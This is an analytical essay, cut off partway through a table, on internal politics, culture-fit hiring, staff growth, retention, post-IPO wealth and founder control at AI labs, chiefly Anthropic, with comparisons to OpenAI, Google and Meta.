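In *Joining OpenAI at 10*, Fidji Simo, an executive who had joined OpenAI four months earlier to run its products, wrote that staff treat successful products as steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and often debate whether even a popular product would be a distraction. A shared goal gives people less reason to care which team achieves it. But a team whose product is under debate has a strong reason to argue that it serves the mission, so people can also use the mission to lobby for their own projects.

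A shared goal lowers the stakes of internal contests only if people trust each other to pursue it. Two researchers who both want to run a lab's most important project have little at stake if each thinks the other would run it equally well. But if each believes the other would endanger humanity, winning control may matter to them more than any salary.

OpenAI's early years suggest that this danger is real. Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman both wanted AGI to benefit everyone. But The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* relays reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey that they argued over whether OpenAI could one day sell AGI to governments, which Amodei found completely unacceptable. Amodei, a leading figure behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, apparently tried to minimise Brockman's influence over that work. He also repeatedly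 felt left out, for example when he wasn't included in a meeting with Barack Obama.

The two complaints are hard to separate. Keeping a colleague away from a project may be a matter of principle, while resentment over a missed meeting sounds more like concern about status. Amodei may not have known how much each motive affected him. Anthropic's president and chief executive therefore know from experience that commitment to a mission doesn't prevent politics, which may be one reason they put so much effort into culture. All seven founders also took equal shares in the company, so they had less to fight over.

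### More work than people

Steve Yegge, a software engineer formerly at Amazon and Google, offered a simpler explanation in *The Anthropic Hive Mind*, the 2026 essay that Sutter criticises. He argued that Anthropic has more work than its staff can do, so they have no need to fight over it.

The model supports this. Suppose that a promotion is worth 10 and that the loser can expect a similar post, worth 8, within a few months. The amount at stake, *W*, is then only 2, so the employee spends 4% of their time lobbying. If the company stops growing and the loser can expect nothing, *W* goes back up to 10 and lobbying to 20%. Lobbying would increase fivefold without any change in the people or their values. Anthropic is still growing fast, so it hasn't yet been tested in this way.

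People also don't always get the work they want, even when there is more than enough work to do. When Vendrov told his manager at Anthropic that he wasn't getting to work on projects he cared about, the manager advised him to work longer hours so that he could do both those projects and what the company needed. This avoided a contest over priorities but took up his free time.

AI agents could use up the surplus. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was producing more code per person and closing more deals per salesperson as agents spread through the company. So far, staff have found plenty of new work checking what the agents produce. But junior technical positions have become a smaller share of the company's hiring, and its hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement instead of technical expertise. If agents do most of the building, people will mainly compete over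 who decides what to build, and Anthropic is hiring more people who expect to make those decisions.

Computing power is already scarce. French-Owen wrote on calv.info that nearly every other cost at OpenAI was negligible compared with what it spent on chips. One niche feature of the coding agent cost as much to run as the entire infrastructure of Segment, the software company he had co-founded. In a 2025 podcast interview, Brockman described deciding which teams get chips as "pain and suffering". Hiring makes these decisions harder because each new researcher also wants chips.

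A fixed rule for sharing out chips would leave people with little to lobby about, but it would sometimes give chips to a weak project while a promising one waited. Powell's *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* shows that rigid practices which seem inefficient can be the best response to lobbying. Milgrom's *Employment contracts, influence activities and efficient organization design* (1987) recommends limiting leaders' discretion especially when a decision matters a great deal to staff but little to the organisation. That describes desk assignments better than the allocation of chips, which matters enormously to a lab.

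A fixed rule for allocating resources also has to bind a lab's leaders. OpenAI set such a rule when it publicly promised 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team, but the team still struggled to get chips. Leaders who can make exceptions will face pressure to do so, and a safety team with no product to sell is badly placed to resist them.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The most serious political crisis at a frontier lab began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned as chief executive within a week.

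All three parts of the model favoured signing. Employees had a lot at stake, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt. A joint threat by nearly the whole company was very likely to succeed. Signing had little downside, while refusing could be awkward once most colleagues had signed. This doesn't show that employees acted out of greed, since the board had barely explained itself and many employees sincerely believed it was destroying the company. The letter is therefore poor evidence of either loyalty to Altman or commitment to the mission.

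Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a former board member, described the politics among the company's leaders in sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025. He said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak, and he didn't send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would make such discussions disappear. After the board removed Altman, Sutskever changed his mind and signed the employees' letter.

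Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's account for some claims without checking them with the people involved. OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's removal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, and that his conduct had not required it. But even if every accusation was false, the company was highly political, since its chief scientist planned the removal for a year and sent his evidence by disappearing email.

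French-Owen joined six months later and saw little politics among the engineers. Both accounts can be true, because much more is at stake in deciding who runs the company than in deciding who runs a software project. A lab can be free of politics for most of its staff while its leaders, who make the decisions that matter most for safety, fight over control.

### Google and Meta

For years Google had two leading AI research groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. Both built large language models, and they competed for talent and computing power. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had sought more independence from Google for years and failed to get it. Google merged the two groups in April 2023, several months after ChatGPT launched, and put Demis Hassabis in charge.

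Milgrom and Roberts pointed out that separating two companies reduces lobbying, because the boss of one can't hand out the other's money. Brain and DeepMind lacked this protection because the same executives controlled the resources of both, and the two groups were rivals that duplicated each other's work. Merging them gave one person the authority to settle their disputes, which probably helped Google combine their efforts on Gemini. But researchers from both groups then had to win over the same leader, and no public data show whether they spent less time on politics after the merger.

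Meta tried to catch up by bringing in outsiders. In June 2025 it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes how a phone call and a memo from Wang won Zuckerberg's trust and led to a bet of more than $100 billion. Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Wang may have been right, but any ambitious employee could see how much they might gain from a single conversation with Zuckerberg. When one person controls that much money, both *W* and *s* are very high.

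Meta also reportedly offered some of its recruits packages worth more than $100 million, far above what most of its existing researchers earned. Milgrom and Roberts describe a similar problem at Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, which bought the company Houston Oil and Minerals in 1980. Tenneco meant to leave Houston Oil independent, but Houston Oil paid its key people large bonuses, and a Tenneco executive insisted on the same standard of pay for everyone. Within a year, 34% of Houston Oil's managers and 25% of its exploration staff had left. A company in this position loses its stars if it levels the pay, but Meta kept the gap, which gives its other researchers a grievance.

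In December 2025 the New York Times reported that Wang had clashed with two senior executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth. They wanted the new models to improve Meta's advertising and social feeds, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. This was a reasonable disagreement about strategy, but Meta had no agreed goal that could settle it.

Meta's 6,500-person Applied AI unit was in open revolt by June 2026, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). Meta had drafted elite engineers into the unit to label data, and even Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reorganisation "atrocious". An engineer who resents being made to label data isn't necessarily playing politics. But the episode tests the idea that plenty of work keeps people content, because Meta had more than enough work for its engineers and they didn't want to do it.

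### Who notices politics

The best-known comparison between Anthropic and its rivals comes from Daniel Freeman, who moved from Google to Anthropic's red team, which attacks models to find dangerous behaviour. Meyer quotes him as saying that competitors contain fiefs that "are low-key at war with each other", and that he had never felt this at Anthropic. Unlike most commentators, he has worked at both companies, and his description of fiefs fits the history of Brain and DeepMind. But he is one current employee in one team, and he compared a company that had been growing very fast with one many times its size.

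People who benefit from internal politics are also unreliable sources on it. A researcher whose projects keep getting chips will naturally think that projects are chosen on merit, while a colleague whose projects keep losing may sincerely see favouritism in the same decisions. In the comments on Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic, someone who holds shares in the company listed the pressures on their own judgement. They thought the value of the shares mattered very little, but mentioned their social circle, their high-status job and the "inner ring dynamics of being in the know". Few insiders are this frank, and even this one could only guess how much each pressure mattered.

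Employees are more convincing witnesses if they keep losing arguments but still think the process is fair, and Vendrov is close to being one. He was unhappy at Anthropic, disagreed with its research and never won an argument, but he thought he lost because his colleagues argued persuasively, not because they schemed. His account suggests that Anthropic had little politics in early 2023, at least as far as a junior employee could see. The company had grown well beyond forty people by the time he left, but it was still tiny compared with its size in 2026.

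A lab that wanted better evidence about its internal politics could survey everyone whose project lost or gained chips or staff in the past year. It could ask whether they knew who had made the decision, whether they understood the reasons and whether they thought a better-connected colleague would have got a different result. If both groups gave similar answers, the lab would have a good case that it has little internal politics.

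## Hiring for the mission and the effect of fast growth

A company's culture changes as people join, pick up habits from their colleagues and leave. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that this flow of people largely determines a company's character. Applicants choose companies that suit them, companies choose applicants who resemble their existing staff, and people who fit badly tend to quit. A company that replaces a few employees a year can keep its character for decades this way. Anthropic hired more than four-fifths of its staff in under two years, so its culture now depends mostly on how well it chose them and how quickly they picked up its habits.

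### The culture interview

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, which tests motives and fit with the mission rather than skill. According to Axios, the company chooses an employee to conduct it using suggested questions rather than a full script. Candidates have to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it.

Anthropic's interviewers check whether candidates put safety first, are kind and modest, and can handle complex problems, and they try to talk poor matches out of joining, according to Huxiu's *拆解Anthropic* (2026), an admiring Chinese analysis of the company. Dario Amodei similarly said shortly before the share sale that he wants people with low egos who work well in teams and care about the public good, according to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026).

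The question about a moral quandary is probably the most useful. An applicant who refused to approve a faulty product and lost a bonus has already given up money on principle, and the interviewer can ask for details that would be hard to invent. But the question favours good storytellers and people old enough to have faced a serious dilemma at work.

Anthropic employees need at least 30 days' tenure and several stages of training before they can interview candidates, a member of its staff explained in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*. According to Meyer, this is because passing on the culture is too important to leave to someone who is still learning it. Thirty days is a short time to learn a culture, so much depends on the training.

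### Questions about money

One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Meyer cites a version from *Time* magazine, in which the interviewer asks whether the candidate would give up the value of their stock if Anthropic held back models because it couldn't guarantee they were safe.

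Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews "since day one". But two former employees told Axios that the interviews did not originally include a question about money, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. The company probably added the question as its shares became more valuable. A source also told Axios that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

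The question is weak because anyone can claim not to care about the shares. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) says that some candidates were reportedly spending more than $4,000 on private coaching, while Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers. A coach could quickly teach the expected answer. The question may also favour people who are already rich, since they can give up shares more easily.

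It could still be useful as a warning. A candidate who hears it learns before accepting the job that Anthropic's leaders might sacrifice the share price, and will find it harder to complain if they do.

Ivan Vendrov remembers his recruiter asking in 2022 whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and adding that "all the co-founders have made the pledge". A binding pledge is much better evidence of motives than an answer in an interview, because it can cost millions of dollars. But a candidate may feel pressure to agree when a recruiter asks, which would make the pledge weaker evidence.

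Anthropic also encouraged early employees to pledge shares to charity. They could pledge up to half of their shares, and the company would add three times as much. Someone with $2 million in shares could therefore give up $1 million and send $4 million to charity. This offer is worth a lot, but only to generous people, so it distinguishes them from selfish people fairly well.

Even so, an employee can be generous without being willing to stop a dangerous project. Someone who has promised shares to a malaria charity has an unselfish reason to want the share price to rise, and might find it harder to support a pause than a colleague who would spend the money on a bigger house.

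Vendrov's own motives for joining Anthropic were probably mixed, and few interviewers could have told them apart. He was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI and expected the Anthropic job to be stressful. Then a co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder's advice. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to join. He probably saw a chance to make AI safer and also enjoyed being close to power.

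### Hiring at other labs

OpenAI hired at least one capable engineer, Calvin French-Owen, whose aims had little to do with safety. He wrote on calv.info that he wanted to learn how the models were trained, work with amazing people and launch a great product. He also thought everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. A lab can evidently find decent people without selecting for its mission, but those people may have no strong view about what it should refuse to do.

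xAI's job adverts have asked applicants for a statement of their exceptional work, which tests ability and ambition more than motives. Meta has relied heavily on pay, and its hiring has risen and fallen sharply. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, told staff in 2026 that a "boom/bust cycle of hiring" and rapid changes in strategy had left entire teams in the lurch, according to Fortune (2026). He admitted that the company had undermined their trust that it would value their expertise. Meta also promised bigger travel and social budgets and better kitchens. These are pleasant things to have, but they won't reassure someone who has watched the company recruit a whole team and then abandon its work.

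The labs increasingly recruit for similar jobs. Epoch AI, a research group, studied the labs' career pages and found that sales and related work was the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Fore looked at Anthropic's openings in August 2026, about 90 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Job adverts are an imperfect guide to hiring, because one advert may lead to ten hires or none. A salesperson can care about safety as much as a researcher does, but will normally also have a revenue target to meet.

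Amodei also wants Anthropic's recruits to influence other labs. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that he asks people who joined because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they rejected. He said that after hearing this about five times, a rival gets sick of it and sets up a team to do the same thing. If this works, the practice spreads, but Anthropic loses some of its advantage in recruiting committed people, who could then find the same practice elsewhere. Amodei would presumably be happy with that trade. However, his account relies on the reasons new employees gave him, and few who joined for the shares would say so to their chief executive.

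### What an interview can filter out

Who a lab hires depends on who applies as well as on how good its interviewers are. Suppose interviewers pass 80% of applicants who are committed to the mission and 30% of those who are not. If half of 1,000 applicants are committed, 400 committed applicants and 150 others pass, so 73% of hires are committed. If only a fifth are committed, 160 committed applicants and 240 others pass, and the committed share of hires drops to 40%.

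The interview multiplies the odds by 80/30, or about 2.7, in both cases. Odds of one to one become 2.7 to one, while odds of one to four become only 0.67 to one. A lab could therefore keep the same standards and still end up with a much less committed staff.

| Committed applicants | Pass rate, committed | Pass rate, others | Committed hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
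| 20%, with coaching | 80% | 50% | 29% |
| 20%, with two separate interviews | 64% | 9% | 64% |

Coaching makes things worse by helping uncommitted applicants pass. A second interview helps a great deal, but it turns away more than a third of the committed applicants. The table also assumes that the second interviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If both ask about the share price, anyone who has learned the right answer will pass twice. References from former colleagues would be a better second test, because the applicant can't rehearse them.

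Anthropic's applicants have almost certainly changed. Nolan reported that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good. In 2021 the company was unproven and had no product, but by 2026 a job there could make an engineer rich. The number of committed applicants may have grown as more people heard of the company and its mission, but the number who want to get rich has surely grown faster.

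### How new the staff are

If a company's headcount doubles every *T* months and nobody leaves, it had 2^(−s/T) times its present staff *s* months ago. All of those people are still there and everyone else has joined since. The share of staff with tenure above *s* is therefore:

*share = 2^(−s/T)*

When a company's headcount doubles at a steady rate, half the staff have been there longer than one doubling time, so median tenure equals the doubling time. A company that has always doubled every nine months has a median tenure of about nine months, regardless of its age.

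Anthropic grew from about 940 employees to 5,300 in the 21 months to September 2026, a doubling time of 21 / log₂(5,300/940), or 8.4 months. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated median tenure at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based this estimate on the company's age and growth, not on personnel records, so it is not independent confirmation, but the arithmetic supports it.

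Two other sources support this. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates 1,929 employees in 2025 and 4,747 in 2026. If these counts are a year apart, the doubling time is 9.2 months. A much weaker source, besthub.dev, puts the median tenure of Anthropic's engineers at ten months and their median experience before joining at 12.2 years. If that is even roughly right, a typical engineer has had far longer to learn how other companies work than how Anthropic does.

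Departures make the staff newer still, because the company has to replace the people who leave. If a constant fraction *d* leaves each month and headcount grows at a continuous monthly rate *g*, median tenure becomes:

*median = ln 2 / (g + d)*

At Anthropic's growth rate, headcount rises by about 8.2% a month (*g*). If 80% of employees stay for two years, about 0.9% leave each month (*d*), and median tenure is 7.6 months. Perfect retention would raise it to only 8.4 months, so a large increase would require slower hiring.

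By the same arithmetic, the 30-day rule for interviewers excludes few employees. At this rate of growth and with no departures, about 92% of employees have been there for more than a month, but only 14% for two years. Limiting interviews to that 14% would preserve more of the old culture, but about 730 people would then have to interview candidates for a company that adds more than 200 employees a month and rejects many applicants for each person it hires.

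French-Owen's account allows a rough estimate of departures from OpenAI. He joined when it had a little over 1,000 employees and, a year later, was in the top 30% by tenure at a company of more than 3,000. Taking the round figures, 30% of 3,000 is 900, so about a tenth of the 1,000 people who were there before him had left. The estimate is sensitive to rounding. If OpenAI had 3,300 employees by then, the share who had left could be as low as 1%, and if he was in the top 25% by tenure, it would be 25% or less.

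### How newcomers learn a culture

Short tenure matters less if newcomers learn the culture quickly. In their 1991 paper *Keeping the Faith*, the organisational researchers J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll used a computer simulation to study how companies pass on their culture as employees come and go. Each simulated employee had a score for how fully they had adopted the culture. Managers and colleagues influenced the score, newcomers were easier to influence than longer-serving employees, and people who fitted badly were more likely to leave.

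Harrison and Carroll varied the model's settings to represent different kinds of organisation, including Japanese-style companies, which hired carefully and lost few people, and fast-growing entrepreneurial firms. The simulated cultures generally settled at a steady strength even though their members kept changing. Fast growth therefore need not destroy a culture, though its eventual strength depends on hiring and socialisation. Their book *Culture and Demography in Organizations* later extended the model to growth and decline, mergers and top management teams.

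A simplified version of the idea, with different equations from theirs, shows how growth weakens a culture. Leaders would like every employee to score *m* out of 100. New hires arrive with an average score of *h* and close half of the gap every *H* months. After *s* months, a new hire's score is:

*m − (m − h) · 2^(−s/H)*

Averaging this over a staff that doubles every *T* months gives the strength of the company's culture, *C*:

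*C = (T·m + H·h) / (T + H)*

The resulting culture is a weighted average of what leaders want and the attitudes new hires bring. When growth is slow, *T* is large and the culture stays close to the leaders' ideal. Faster growth moves it towards the new hires' attitudes.

Newcomers also learn from their colleagues, most of whom may be new too. If leaders and the average colleague influence them equally, the effect on the culture is the same as if the company were doubling twice as fast. The table uses *m* = 90, *h* = 50 and *H* = 6 months.

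| Doubling time | Culture score, learning only from leaders | Culture score, learning from leaders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 82 | 77 |
| 12 months | 77 | 70 |
| 8 months | 73 | 66 |
| 4 months | 66 | 60 |

If a company doubles in size every eight months, close to Anthropic's rate, and newcomers also learn from colleagues, the culture score settles at 66. If better hiring raises the average newcomer from 50 to 70, the score rises to 78, slightly higher than at a company that grew a third as fast and hired less carefully. Culture interviews therefore matter most when a company is growing quickly, which is also when money is most likely to attract uncommitted applicants.

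Leaders can also try to increase their own influence on new employees. Amodei's fortnightly talks probably help, because an employee who joined last week hears the same hour-long talk as one who joined in 2021. But he can't show each new manager how to respond when an engineer reports that a launch isn't ready. New managers will learn this from their own managers, who may have arrived only a few months earlier.

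The numbers in the table are invented, and no lab has published a score like this. Simulations can also mislead in less obvious ways. *Shape up or ship out* (Kitts and Trowbridge, 2007) revisited a formal model of cultural transmission to examine how robust earlier published conclusions were and when they held. A small change in the assumptions about who influences whom can matter, and influence through a lab's real network of friends, managers and Slack channels is much more complicated than the influence of an average colleague.

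### Retention

Anthropic's defenders often cite its retention as evidence of a strong culture. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its employees and OpenAI 67%. According to Huxiu, these are the shares of employees still there two years after joining, in data from 2021 to 2023. That works out to about 11% of staff leaving Anthropic each year and 18% leaving OpenAI.

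Anthropic had at most about 300 employees during those years. More than nine in ten of its current staff joined later, so we can infer almost nothing about them from the 80% retention rate. The sample is also small. If it covers 85 people, which was the whole company at the start of 2023, chance could move the rate by eight or nine percentage points in either direction. SignalFire put retention at 78% for Google DeepMind, nearly the same as for Anthropic, and at 64% for Meta. Some of DeepMind's British researchers have signed non-compete agreements that can stop them from working for a rival for up to a year, so these contracts may explain its high retention as much as its culture does.

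SignalFire also counted moves between the labs. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were increasingly more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. Huxiu gives ratios of 8.2 to one for OpenAI and 10.6 to one for DeepMind. Part of the OpenAI ratio reflects the lab's size, since it had about two and a half times as many employees as Anthropic in late 2023. If people at both labs had been equally likely to move to the other, OpenAI would still have lost two and a half times as many. Adjusting for size leaves a ratio of roughly three to one for OpenAI, which is still a clear preference for Anthropic. The mission, better models or the hope of a bigger gain on the shares could explain this preference.

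Commitment to the mission may explain why few Anthropic employees left for Meta during its 2025 recruiting campaign, but so may the rising value of their shares. According to Huxiu, Anthropic refused to raise the pay of people Meta approached and lost only two, both of whom had worked at Meta before, while OpenAI lost dozens. Anthropic's valuation tripled between March and September that year, from about $61.5 billion to $183 billion. An employee with $5 million in unvested shares could have turned Meta down for purely financial reasons, and the rise in valuation would have justified that decision within months.

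You generally can't tell from retention whether employees stay because they believe in the mission or because they have unvested shares. Someone who receives $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $2 million for every year they leave early. That is an excellent reason to stay, even for an employee who has lost all interest in the mission. Few people give up as much money for their beliefs as Jacob Coxon did when he left before his shares vested.

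High retention could weaken a culture. In Harrison and Carroll's simulation, people who fit the culture badly tend to leave, which raises the average fit of those who remain. Valuable unvested shares keep such people in their jobs. They may work hard and complain little, but newcomers will still learn the culture partly from them.

Newer evidence on Anthropic's staff is limited and less favourable. Revelio Labs, which also estimates employee sentiment from public professional data, rated sentiment at Anthropic as neutral in 2026, down from the previous year. The measure is rough, because people seldom write frankly about their employer under their own names, but it covers a period when most of the present staff were there.

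### What the share sale changed

At the offer price of $83, the average stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore. An estimated 598 employees, excluding founders, had more than $100 million each. At SpaceX, a much older company, about 400 current and former employees reached that level after its own listing.

Large holders pull up the average, so a typical employee probably has far less than $40 million. The 598 make up about 11% of the staff, and Anthropic had roughly that many employees partway through 2024. The value of an employee's stake therefore probably depends much more on when they joined than on what they do. Kedrosky made the same point about early and late hires, though EconoTimes notes that he gave no figures. Ignoring dilution, a $1 million grant made at the September 2025 valuation would have been worth about $8 million at the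 offer price. A $1 million grant made at the $965 billion valuation that Fortune reported for the funding round before the listing would have been worth about $1.6 million.

One engineer can be five times as wealthy as another with the same title and skills because they joined nine months earlier, when the share price was lower. Anthropic doesn't negotiate individual offers, which should prevent some resentment over pay, but it can't give newcomers the old share price. Early employees may also find it easier to say that money doesn't matter to them, since they have already made more of it.

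The wealth could improve the culture in some ways. Employees who can afford to lose their jobs have less to fear from contradicting a senior colleague. People who stayed only for their shares can leave once they are free to sell. A newcomer who receives shares at a valuation above $1 trillion is unlikely to see them multiply by ten, so applicants looking for a quick fortune may prefer a younger company. Those who still apply to Anthropic may be more interested in the work.

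But committed employees can leave too. An engineer who joined to make AI safer and now has $100 million could leave to fund a research institute, and might do more good that way. Anthropic would then lose some of the people who know its original culture best, for reasons unrelated to disappointment. A rise in departures over the next year or two will therefore be hard to interpret without knowing who leaves and what they do next.

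### Agreement and conformity

A lab that hires for shared beliefs should expect its employees to agree. Interviews at Anthropic convinced the journalist Rowland Manthorpe that the company's warnings about AI were sincere. In *Notes on Anthropic*, Manthorpe observed that the warnings come directly from the top and that people repeat them throughout the organisation.

Manthorpe also describes interviewing Miles McCain, an Anthropic researcher, about the danger of AI misleading people. After the interview, McCain mentioned that a former professor of his expected AI to improve the quality of advice enormously, and Manthorpe told him that he should have said so earlier. McCain may just have been answering the questions. But if many employees mention hopeful arguments only after the interview, outsiders will think that the staff agree more than they do, and new colleagues may think so too.

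Agreement is fine if the shared belief is true, but people who agree may stop checking whether it is. In another simulation from 1991, the organisational theorist James March studied companies whose members learned a set of official beliefs, while the companies slowly updated those beliefs by copying the members who knew better. A company ended up knowing more when newcomers adopted the official beliefs slowly, because it had time to learn from them first. Moderate turnover also helped by bringing in people who didn't yet think like everyone else.

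In the model of a growing company, faster socialisation always made the culture stronger, but in March's model it also made the company less likely to discover its own mistakes. A lab can preserve its culture and still discover its mistakes only if newcomers adopt some things quickly, such as honesty about test results, and keep their own opinions about others, such as how likely a catastrophe is or whether Anthropic should be building these models at all.

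New employees have a practical reason to conform even when nobody pressures them. Researchers who analysed 10.24 million internal emails at a mid-sized technology firm measured how closely each employee's language matched that of colleagues. Employees who adapted quickly at the start were less likely to lose their jobs, but no less likely to resign. Writing like one's colleagues may therefore have little to do with wanting to be there. A lab whose employees write as much as Anthropic's do could mistake their use of its vocabulary for belief in its mission.

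Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. The former employees' account and the picture of a company where everyone thinks alike could both be accurate. Thousands of newcomers could repeat the founders' warnings in good faith without having thought about them for as long as the founders have, or being willing to give up as much because of them.

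Fortune (2026) quoted Samuel Marks as saying that more senior employees are more concerned. They may be more worried because they know more about the models, in which case newcomers should become more worried as they learn. But many senior people joined when most recruits came from the AI safety community, and they were probably worried before they arrived. If that explains the difference, newcomers, who already far outnumber the people who hired them, may never become as worried.

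## Founders who stay and the votes they hold

If most of a lab's staff are too new to have absorbed its purpose, the founders may have to keep it on course. Anthropic relied on this idea when it sold shares to the public. In its prospectus it called its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The argument goes roughly like this:

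- Founders hold the mission more firmly than people who join later.
- Several founders can carry it into different parts of a large company.
- They keep enough power to act on it.
- So a lab whose founders stay will not drift from its mission.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because sincere founders can drift too and take the company with them. The argument also depends on their judgement staying sound, which is much harder to check than whether they still work there.

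### What Anthropic's founders have given up

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in January 2021 with Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. All seven were still leading it after it went public in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). About 11% of ordinary Anthropic employees leave each year, according to SignalFire's figures. If each founder had been equally likely to leave, the chance of all seven staying that long would have been roughly 1%. The mission, their friendship or the rising value of their shares could explain why they stayed.

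The number of Anthropic founders depends on whether Ben Mann counts as one. Mann, who helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, has worked at Anthropic since its founding and co-leads its experimental Labs team. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found a footnote on page 248 of the prospectus saying that Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder" but will have no say over the founders' special share. Anthropic had called him a co-founder in an announcement twelve days earlier, and a spokesperson said it was still fair to call him one. Mann has stayed too, so counting him would slightly improve the retention record.

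The seven founders have nearly equal stakes. Amodei said on a podcast in 2025 that they had split the company fairly evenly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the prospectus lists about 240 million shares for each founder. At the offer price of $83, each stake is worth about $20 billion. If Amodei had kept half of the founders' shares, his would be worth about $70 billion. He may not have expected the shares to be worth so much, but the split suggests that he cared more about keeping the team together than about maximising his own share.

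Equal share splits don't always indicate a healthy team. Thomas Hellmann and Noam Wasserman, who study entrepreneurship, found that start-ups whose founders divided the shares equally tended to raise money at lower valuations. They thought the split itself probably didn't cause this. Some teams split equally to avoid an awkward negotiation, and founders who avoid awkward conversations with each other may also struggle to negotiate with investors. Anthropic's founders had already worked together at OpenAI, so they had less reason to avoid the subject.

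The founders have also pledged to give most of the money away. Lichtenberg reported that each has pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity, while Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that they had pledged 80% of their wealth. For people who own little besides Anthropic shares, the two pledges are nearly the same. The pledge seems to have grown since 2022, when Ivan Vendrov's recruiter mentioned two-thirds of equity. At the offer price, 80% of each founder's equity is worth about $16 billion, or $112 billion in total.

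However, the founders can revoke the pledge, according to a profile on Huxiu. Keeping it would still leave each of them with about $4 billion. If the share price halved, a founder would lose $2 billion personally, and the causes they support would lose $8 billion. The pledge therefore makes it less likely that greed drives their decisions, but they still have good reasons to want a high share price. Outsiders can track some of the founders' holdings, because directors and senior executives of listed American companies must report changes in them. Giving away $5 billion in the next two years would be much stronger evidence of a founder's commitment than renewing the promise.

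In 2003, as a second-year student at Caltech, Amodei wrote in the student newspaper that his classmates were too indifferent to the coming war in Iraq, according to Huxiu. He urged them to protest and not to become technicians without morals who operate the machinery of war as casually as they do calculations. People can change a great deal in 23 years, but his moral seriousness clearly didn't begin as a way to make money.

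The founders plausibly care more about the mission than the average recent hire does, but they also care more about the company. An engineer who concludes that Anthropic should stop training frontier models can find another job within weeks, whereas a founder would have to admit that the main work of their adult life had become harmful. Founders may therefore find it unusually hard to recognise when the company no longer serves its mission.

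### How many people seven founders can reach

At the start of 2023, Anthropic had about 12 employees for each of its seven founders. By September 2026, it had 757 for each founder. A founder would need about 126 hours to spend ten minutes with each of those 757 people.

Still, seven founders working in different areas can do much more than one, because more employees have a founder nearby who can explain why the company turned down a contract or delayed a model. Kaplan is the chief science officer, Brown has run the computing side, Olah started the team that studies how models work inside, and Clark has led work on policy. A new researcher on Olah's team can watch how he reacts to a disappointing result, and probably learns more from that than from an all-hands talk.

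But five of the seven founders came from research or engineering, so Anthropic's many new salespeople are less likely to work near a founder. Those salespeople are also the employees most likely to have to choose between the mission and a customer's money.

Anthropic's seven founders can also pass on different versions of the mission. One might tell a team that the company must stay at the frontier to have any influence, while another tells a different team that it must be ready to fall behind. Both could be describing the company's strategy honestly, but the two teams would make different decisions about a risky launch. The founders therefore need to keep talking to each other as well as to staff.

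### Founding teams at other labs

Of the five labs in the table, only Anthropic has kept all its founders. More founders may have left the other four since the dates given.

| Lab | Founders | Still there | Date of count | Age of lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | November 2026 | 5.8 years |
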